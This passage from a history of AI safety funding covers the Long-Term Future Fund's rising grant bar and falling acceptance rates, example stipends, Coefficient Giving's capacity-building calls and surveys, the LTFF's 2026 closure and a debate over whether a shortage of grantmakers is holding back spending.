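| $5 million | 2.5 | A recent master's graduate studies safety evaluations with a senior researcher, 9 months | $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A computer science PhD graduate moves into agent foundations, 1 year | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A junior software engineer continues alignment research, with a budget for upskilling, 6 months | $40,000 |

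Each row shows a grant the fund would add if its budget grew to that size. The 2.9 bar lay between the first two rows, so in August 2023 the fund could be confident of affording only the physicist. The physicist's stipend was $1,875 a month, less than a third of the junior engineer's $6,667, and the lower cost must have helped the physicist's application.

The graduate in the third case had already received money to learn machine learning for safety, without substantial results, and now wanted $85,000 to try agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. The LTFF might have funded this request at the bar of 2.0 it used until November 2022. The junior engineer would have needed a lower bar than the fund had ever used. It seems strange that the engineer ranks below someone whose first grant achieved little, but the examples include almost no information about how good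 each applicant was, which Zhang and Parikh named as a weakness of the method.

They also admitted that scores were imprecise for applications far from the bar. Managers mostly asked how likely an application was to pass, and once that was clear they did not score it carefully, so the order of applications near 2.5 is more reliable than the order of those far above or below it. Most scores were not based on a calculation like Gleave's price for an hour of research. In a comment under the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report, a manager guessed that managers explicitly estimated value in only 5 to 20% of evaluations.

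In Zhang's question thread, one manager estimated that someone just good enough to fund would be worth $1 million to $2 million in donations in 2028. The manager reasoned that supporting one more alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year, and that at a discount rate of 10% a year, paying that forever is equivalent to $1 million today, or $1.6 million in 2028. This calculation estimates what such a person costs, which equals their value only if funders have set the bar in the right place. The manager conceded that someone exactly at the bar adds little beyond the cost of paying them. Another manager's guess ranged from $500,000 to $10 million. Both estimates are far too imprecise to determine whether a particular applicant should get a six-month stipend.

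### The typical promising graduate

In the August post, Zhang described a kind of applicant the fund often saw, someone about to graduate or just graduated from an Ivy League or comparable university. These applicants wanted to pursue a research idea that excited their mentor but not the fund's managers, take an introductory course on AI safety, or spend some months reading and thinking about which catastrophic risks matter most. They had been to a local effective altruism group or a conference and were clearly more able than average, but nothing about them was exceptional.

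Zhang thought the median application like this was just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The graduate would probably have got the money in the summer of 2022 but not a year later. A stronger track record, more signs of dedication or evidence of unusual talent could change the result, as could any hint of dishonesty. The higher bar therefore affected ordinary upskilling grants most. The manager who priced a researcher in Zhang's thread added that, for many grants at this level, most of the expected benefit comes from the chance that the person turns out to be surprisingly good. If so, a higher bar also excludes some people whose talent isn't visible yet, and the LTFF had no data on how many such people there were.

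### Acceptance rates fall by half

Zhang and colleagues report that from May 2023 to March 2024 the LTFF accepted 23.7% of the applications it did not reject at a glance, down from 50.0% in the previous 16 months.

The higher bar alone could account for this. If half of all applications passed at first, removing 28% of those would leave 36% of all applications, and putting the bottom 40% of the remainder on hold would leave about 22%. This estimate overstates the bar's effect, because the first period already included several months of the higher bar and the fund expected to release some of the held grants later.

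Zhang and Parikh thought that applications had improved in 2023, in which case standards tightened by more than the acceptance rates suggest. On the other hand, managers rejected 19% of applications at a glance in the second period, down from about 25%, so the later acceptance rate probably counts some weak applications that they would earlier have excluded. Counting every application, the acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3%.

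The fund still approved some large study stipends. In August 2023 it gave someone $70,000 for six months of study to move into alignment research, with a professor as adviser. In February 2024 it gave another career changer $61,000 for six months of study. Both grants come to more than $10,000 a month, about as much as the most generous stipends of 2022 and early 2023.

### A master's degree or a MATS graduate

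Two master's degrees appeared only in the $10 million band of the August post, and they looked like some of the easiest grants to cut. Yet in September 2023, about when the bar peaked, the LTFF began paying $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's tuition for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he planned to work on technical tools for governing AI. As an undergraduate there, he had a perfect grade average and had started and led the university's AI alignment group. Some managers doubted his research plans, but they did not think this mattered much for a grant meant to build skills.

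They decided by comparing Mukobi with marginal MATS graduates, the people who would otherwise get the money. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at directing and motivating himself. A master's student also has more company and support than someone doing research alone, and the degree would help if he later wanted a PhD or a policy job. But he might get less mentorship in alignment than someone extending a MATS project. MATS had evidently become a standard for judging people outside it, which makes sense because the fund's managers had seen dozens of MATS graduates and had only a few hours for each new applicant.

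Mukobi later told the LTFF that the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, and four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him. He finished in March instead of June, so he did not need all the money. These are good results, but he was already an excellent student and would probably have done well with a part-time job too.

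### What was the independent research worth?

Another success, harder to value, was the LTFF's support for Logan Smith and his collaborator Hoagy Cunningham. The fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. The two used sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that split a language model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Researchers can then work out what each feature represents. Zhang considered this line of work, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. He also believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported.

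A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft of the write-up and strongly disagreed. Anthropic had published similar work around the same time, and this person thought only Anthropic's paper contained enough evidence to be worth building on. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to judge it. If Anthropic would have published anyway, the field would have had the main result without the LTFF's grants. In that case, the grants' clearest benefit may be the people they trained, if Zhang was right about the hiring.

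The LTFF then raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, because the area's recent progress had attracted other funders and employers. Zhang called the change mild to moderate, but it made it harder for others to follow the same route, including beginners who chose the topic because of its success.

### Just above and just below the bar

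In November 2023 Parikh published a list of applications that the Long-Term Future Fund had very narrowly rejected, again as fictional versions of real ones. In one, a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies asked for $50,000 to spend six months taking courses, running interpretability experiments and preparing for interviews at AI safety organisations. He had changed careers successfully before and had never asked for funding. The sum was half his old pay for the same period, which implies that he had earned about $200,000 a year. Under the LTFF's usual 70% rule he could have asked for $70,000.

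A commenter asked whether the fund ever offered such people less, since a 20% cut makes a grant 25% more cost-effective and might lift it over the bar. Parikh said it did so fairly regularly, but many applicants had alternatives good enough to make the smaller sum unattractive. He also said there was no sharp drop in quality between grants just over the bar and the rejected ones. This was good news for donors, because their next dollar would fund something about as good as the last. It also meant that the software engineer's chances depended heavily on the month he applied. By the spring of 2024 the bar had come down, and Zhang told donors to read the November list as grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

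A later Long-Term Future Fund list gave nine fictional examples of applications near the funding bar, some narrowly accepted and others narrowly rejected. One reader complained that it did not say which were which. None of the nine is simply a stipend for study. They include $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models, by someone who had already published at major conferences, and $175,000 for three years of a PhD. The only fieldbuilding example is a request for $50,000 for one year of a project in Southeast Asia. The project had grown from 20 to more than 250 active participants, and 45% of the people it first contacted had stayed involved. These applicants look more experienced than Zhang's typical graduate of 2023, which may mean that competition near the bar had become stiffer. However, nine fictional examples chosen to interest donors are weak evidence of a trend.

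## From open calls to recruiting founders, 2024–2026

In August 2024 Open Philanthropy opened a call for capacity-building projects, one of two that replaced its 2021 request for outreach proposals. It covered work on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Rose and Bergal offered money for training and mentorship programmes, events, discussion groups, and material such as books, podcasts and videos. Individuals and organisations could apply for anything from a small personal grant to several years' support for an organisation. The call generally excluded research, so a university laboratory might get money for a summer fellowship but not for its ordinary experiments.

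A companion call funds courses, fellowships, conferences and similar programmes on biosecurity, forecasting, effective altruism and other subjects. Both calls were still open in 2026. Coefficient Giving now aims to make most decisions within three months, up from eight weeks in 2024.

Rose and Bergal expected these projects to reduce risk by bringing new people into the field, helping people already in it meet, and improving public discussion of AI. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal (2026) argued that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life almost doubles their own lifetime impact. In her experience, courses and events can also persuade people to join the field, even when they are not exceptionally good. People who had only read about the problem online meet others at the same stage and begin to seriously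 consider changing careers. The doubling assumes that the friend would otherwise never have joined. If the friend would have joined two years later anyway, the gain is only two years of work.

### Money for one person's career change

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is the nearest equivalent to an LTFF upskilling grant for people who want to retrain on their own. It pays for degrees, unpaid internships and independent study, and is open to people at any career stage and in any country. Suitable applicants include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, and Coefficient Giving tries to answer within six weeks.

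Coefficient Giving may turn down a promising applicant who already has equivalent funding, because its money would make little difference. The rule makes sense, but it brings back the adverse selection that worried Gleave. It removes applicants whom a university or another funder has already backed, and reviewers must judge the rest from two short statements, a CV, a transcript and perhaps a brief interview.

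Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients, all of whom went on to relevant work. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, used her grant for a summer of study and a master's degree, and now tests AI models at the UK AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai received three to six months' support to move into technical AI safety, switched to an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and then got a job there. He estimated that without the grant his move would have come several months later. Gaining several months of a good researcher's time may well justify a grant, but it is a much smaller benefit than gaining a whole career. Gleave had suspected that PhD funding also mostly helped people start sooner. The funder chose these four successes, so they don't show how often such grants fail.

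In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began assessing these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses and makes career grants. The arrangement was to last several weeks, and Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. BlueDot has taught many beginners and should be good at judging them, but it depends on Coefficient Giving for money, so its judgment is not fully independent.

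### What people said had influenced them

Open Philanthropy's main evidence for capacity building comes from asking people how they entered the field. For the 2020 survey it cited in its 2021 call, it invited 242 people and got answers from 217. It offered each of them $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Advisers also weighted each respondent by their guess at the value of that person's career, so many of the results gave more weight to influences on highly rated people.

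Projects differed much less in their effect than Eli Rose, who wrote up the survey, had thought they might. He had considered it plausible that a few would have more than 100 times the effect of the rest. Among student and local groups, though, four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 40 to 55% of the total effect. Some of this concentration may come from the choice of respondents, since advisers recommended people they already knew of. Some advisers also worked at organisations the survey asked about. Rose thought that most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, before MATS existed.

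In 2023 the team ran a similar survey of 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. One question asked for the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting any answers. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. These are some of the answers:

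| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX, two technical bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The bootcamps, MATS and the online course most resemble the training covered in this history, and at most 18 people, about 5%, named any of them. These programmes were all new, and in the 2020 data Rose had noticed a delay of two to four years between people first hearing of these ideas and coming to the notice of Open Philanthropy's advisers. The low numbers in 2023 therefore do not mean that the programmes failed. Still, the survey is far stronger evidence for student groups and careers advice than for courses or stipends. The 60% figure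 also doesn't show what would have happened without the money, because someone who sincerely names a student group as a major influence might have reached the same job anyway through a book or a friend.

Bergal added accounts of individual careers, some of which combine several of these grants. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn used an LTFF grant to begin AI safety research alongside his PhD. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, attended its pilot after two research organisations had turned him down, which fits Linsefors's argument that rejection was a weak signal. Bergal chose people whose work she considered important, so these accounts illustrate how the grants can work but not how often they do. She also acknowledged that capacity building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting ideas to the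 public or by giving influence to people who misuse it, such as FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. She still judged the overall effect very positive.

### One course, and the size of the budget

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave it $18,800 in early 2023. The amount had reached £245,895 by July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024). Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists a grant of £845,790, about $1.04 million, for January 2025. Open Philanthropy first set that grant at £817,200 and updated it in May.

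The 2025 grant is about 30 times the size of the average LTFF grant from 2022–23 and, like the LTFF's grant to MATS, it took only one review. The short public descriptions of the grants include no student numbers or results, so an outsider cannot work out the cost per engineer trained or how many of those engineers found safety jobs.

MATS has published more about its participants and their later jobs. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was some students' side project. The first cohort had five participants. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, accepts 4 to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife works at MATS. Many of these alumni, like those in the earlier MATS survey, might have found safety jobs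 without the programme.

Coefficient Giving's public lists include 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, or nearly $1.8 million each. That average is probably too high. Berger wrote that the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants worth $157 million, or less than $800,000 each. If the lists were complete, all the other teams together would have made fewer than 26 grants. The capacity-building team usually makes smaller grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, it had made over 1,080 by early 2024, worth more than $350 million, or roughly $325,000 each. The $400 million total is also uncertain because it leaves out unpublished grants but includes all of Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which also supports work on other risks.

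### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF shrank while Coefficient Giving grew. The LTFF granted $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. A rough estimate from 2026 puts its giving at about $3 million a year and its staff at the equivalent of one full-time person, though the fund had not published a payout report for a long time.

In August 2026 EA Funds announced that the LTFF would close. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that few others supported AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017, but several funders now make many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and fieldbuilding. The LTFF's managers planned to give away the remaining balance in a last round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

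The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team and so avoids the reliance on part-time managers that Bergal had criticised. It concentrates on technical AI safety and governance and treats fieldbuilding as a supporting activity. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". The fund is betting that large donations will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use them. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund and does not think its 2023 recommendation of the LTFF applies to it.

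It is not yet clear how many study stipends the new fund will pay. If it pays few, beginners will depend more on Coefficient Giving and BlueDot. In 2023, the LTFF and Open Philanthropy separated partly to avoid that kind of dependence.

### Why money waits for grantmakers

By 2026 Coefficient Giving had more money for AI than its staff could find grants for. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants there, appealed for applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, and more from dozens of other donors.

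He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The lower figure is close to the average the budget requires. Bergal's team of 11 made up a third of AI grantmaking capacity in March, which implies about 33 grantmakers in total, who would each need to move about $30 million. By a broader count, Coefficient Giving has 70 AI safety staff, probably because that count includes people who do not investigate grants.

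Coefficient Giving has to investigate each grant before making it, and its existing staff have no time to take on more. Muehlhauser said that hiring rounds often ended with fewer hires than planned. When a strong candidate declined, the position usually went unfilled because there was no slightly weaker candidate to hire instead. The millions that the candidate would have granted then went unspent for another year. That money can still be granted later, so the harm comes from the delay, which matters most if dangerous AI is close.

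The capacity-building team's figures are consistent with this. It committed about $15 million per member in 2021, when it had four people, and nearly $14 million per member in 2025, when it had 11, so its giving grew roughly in step with its staff. But the technical safety team's giving more than tripled in one year, from $46 million to $157 million. Berger credited a detailed request for proposals and did not mention new staff. The team had also changed its approval process for that request to move faster.

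Muehlhauser's team, by contrast, put less effort into open calls and turned to active grantmaking. In this approach, staff look for a gap in the field, outline an organisation that could fill it, recruit a founder and help the founder get started. His examples of gaps included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. The team had received no good applications for many such projects, and as its members came to expect powerful AI sooner, they were less willing to wait for them.

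Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging an application. Most of the work comes before there is anything to fund, and a new organisation usually can't spend as much as an established one. Berger argued in his letter that the effort becomes worthwhile later, once the organisation has grown, and accepted that AI giving might therefore not rise dramatically in 2026. Muehlhauser's forecasts are in some tension with this. He expected new hires to direct at least $30 million each in grants, but also expected most of his team's added staff time to go into strategy and active grantmaking.

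Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026 to free up staff. The *Request for Proposals* covered six subjects, including policy development and law, and funded training programmes as well as research. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. The call discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, so it was unlikely to attract many of the founders the team now wanted. Governance training programmes could still apply to the capacity-building call, which stayed open.

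Some readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers. That is 28 people per grantmaker, and many of them work for companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the people who could join the field if they had funding mattered more, and that finding them was a large part of the job. Abramovitch answered that if money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead. Another commenter, who had done some work helping to start new organisations, thought that founding one project yourself usually achieves more than getting others to found two. If so, some of the people Coefficient Giving hires as grantmakers might achieve more as the founders it is trying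 to find.

### Could the money go to organisations that already exist?

The blogger Scott Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers to spend its money. As a quick illustration, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well by Coefficient Giving's own standards. Three of them, Palisade, Apollo and METR, study dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI systems. The other two are MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. The grants would total $50 million, more than the minimum that Muehlhauser expected from a new hire in a year. Nobody would have to discover these organisations or recruit their founders.

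Alexander had also worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. SFF made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. It hires people who know the field to spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works. He also wanted to know if grantmaking is so hard that SFF does more harm than good, because then he thought SFF should stop and he would stop helping.

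Muehlhauser would not discuss particular organisations, but he gave four reasons why a good one might still have a funding gap:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone but Coefficient Giving is harder to get.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
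- It is waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate.

An organisation may have a funding gap because it wants other funders or because its next project falls below the bar. These reasons answer Alexander's point that visible gaps are easy places to put the money, but they would apply however many people Coefficient Giving employed. Outdated checks and delayed renewals do come from a lack of staff, but updating checks and processing renewals is the kind of work that SFF's temporary evaluators do, and Muehlhauser did not explain why Coefficient Giving could not hire some. As another commenter pointed out, Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year, so the dispute was mainly about how much more they should get.

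Muehlhauser replied that SFF's evaluators respond to applications, whereas his new staff would mostly develop strategy and recruit founders, which takes more time and knowledge. This is a good answer to Alexander's dilemma, because creating a new organisation can be much harder than judging a known one, but it does not explain why the easy grants should be delayed. He added that he knew unfavourable things about some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. In June his colleague Julian Hazell said that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

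Alexander also complained that appeals like this one lead thousands of able people to apply for jobs that turn out to require years of experience. Muehlhauser said that his team had hired four people, including Hazell, straight from university or graduate school, and that all four had soon directed large sums. A reader noted that they had all attended Harvard or Oxford. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell recalled that he took the job partly because it was the only one in AI safety open to him and his savings were running out. Muehlhauser conceded that he could hire only so many beginners before he needed more experienced people to manage them.

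### Training newcomers when time may be short

If AI systems soon outperform human researchers, people who start training now may not be ready in time to help. Berger wrote in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving's leaders were paying more attention to this possibility, and that Claire Zabel was building a team to prepare for it. He also thought technical AI safety was now limited more by money and people than by promising research directions, which is a reason to keep training people. Bergal still considered capacity building "massively underrated" and thought many of the people now joining research and policy organisations would do more good by founding or helping to lead fieldbuilding projects.

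Neither estimated how quickly training has to produce results. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Bergal interviewed, thought the field was somewhat better off each year because of capacity building done that year or the year before. If he is right, much of the work helps soon enough to matter even if powerful AI is only a few years away. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bergal's post, who expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, would already give less priority to people at the earliest stages. Another commenter replied that most people in AI safety have their impact through something other than research, and that able newcomers can use AI to make up for missing experience.

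The answer probably depends on how much a person still has to learn. If the delay of two to four years in the 2020 survey still holds, the funder's advisers will notice a student who first hears about AI risk in late 2026 between late 2028 and late 2030. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer finishing a master's degree in data science, needed much less time. Career funding from Open Philanthropy paid for four months of part-time study and internships, and in 2023 he joined Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Short timelines favour grants to people like him over grants to university groups, even though the funder's surveys provide the strongest evidence for university groups.
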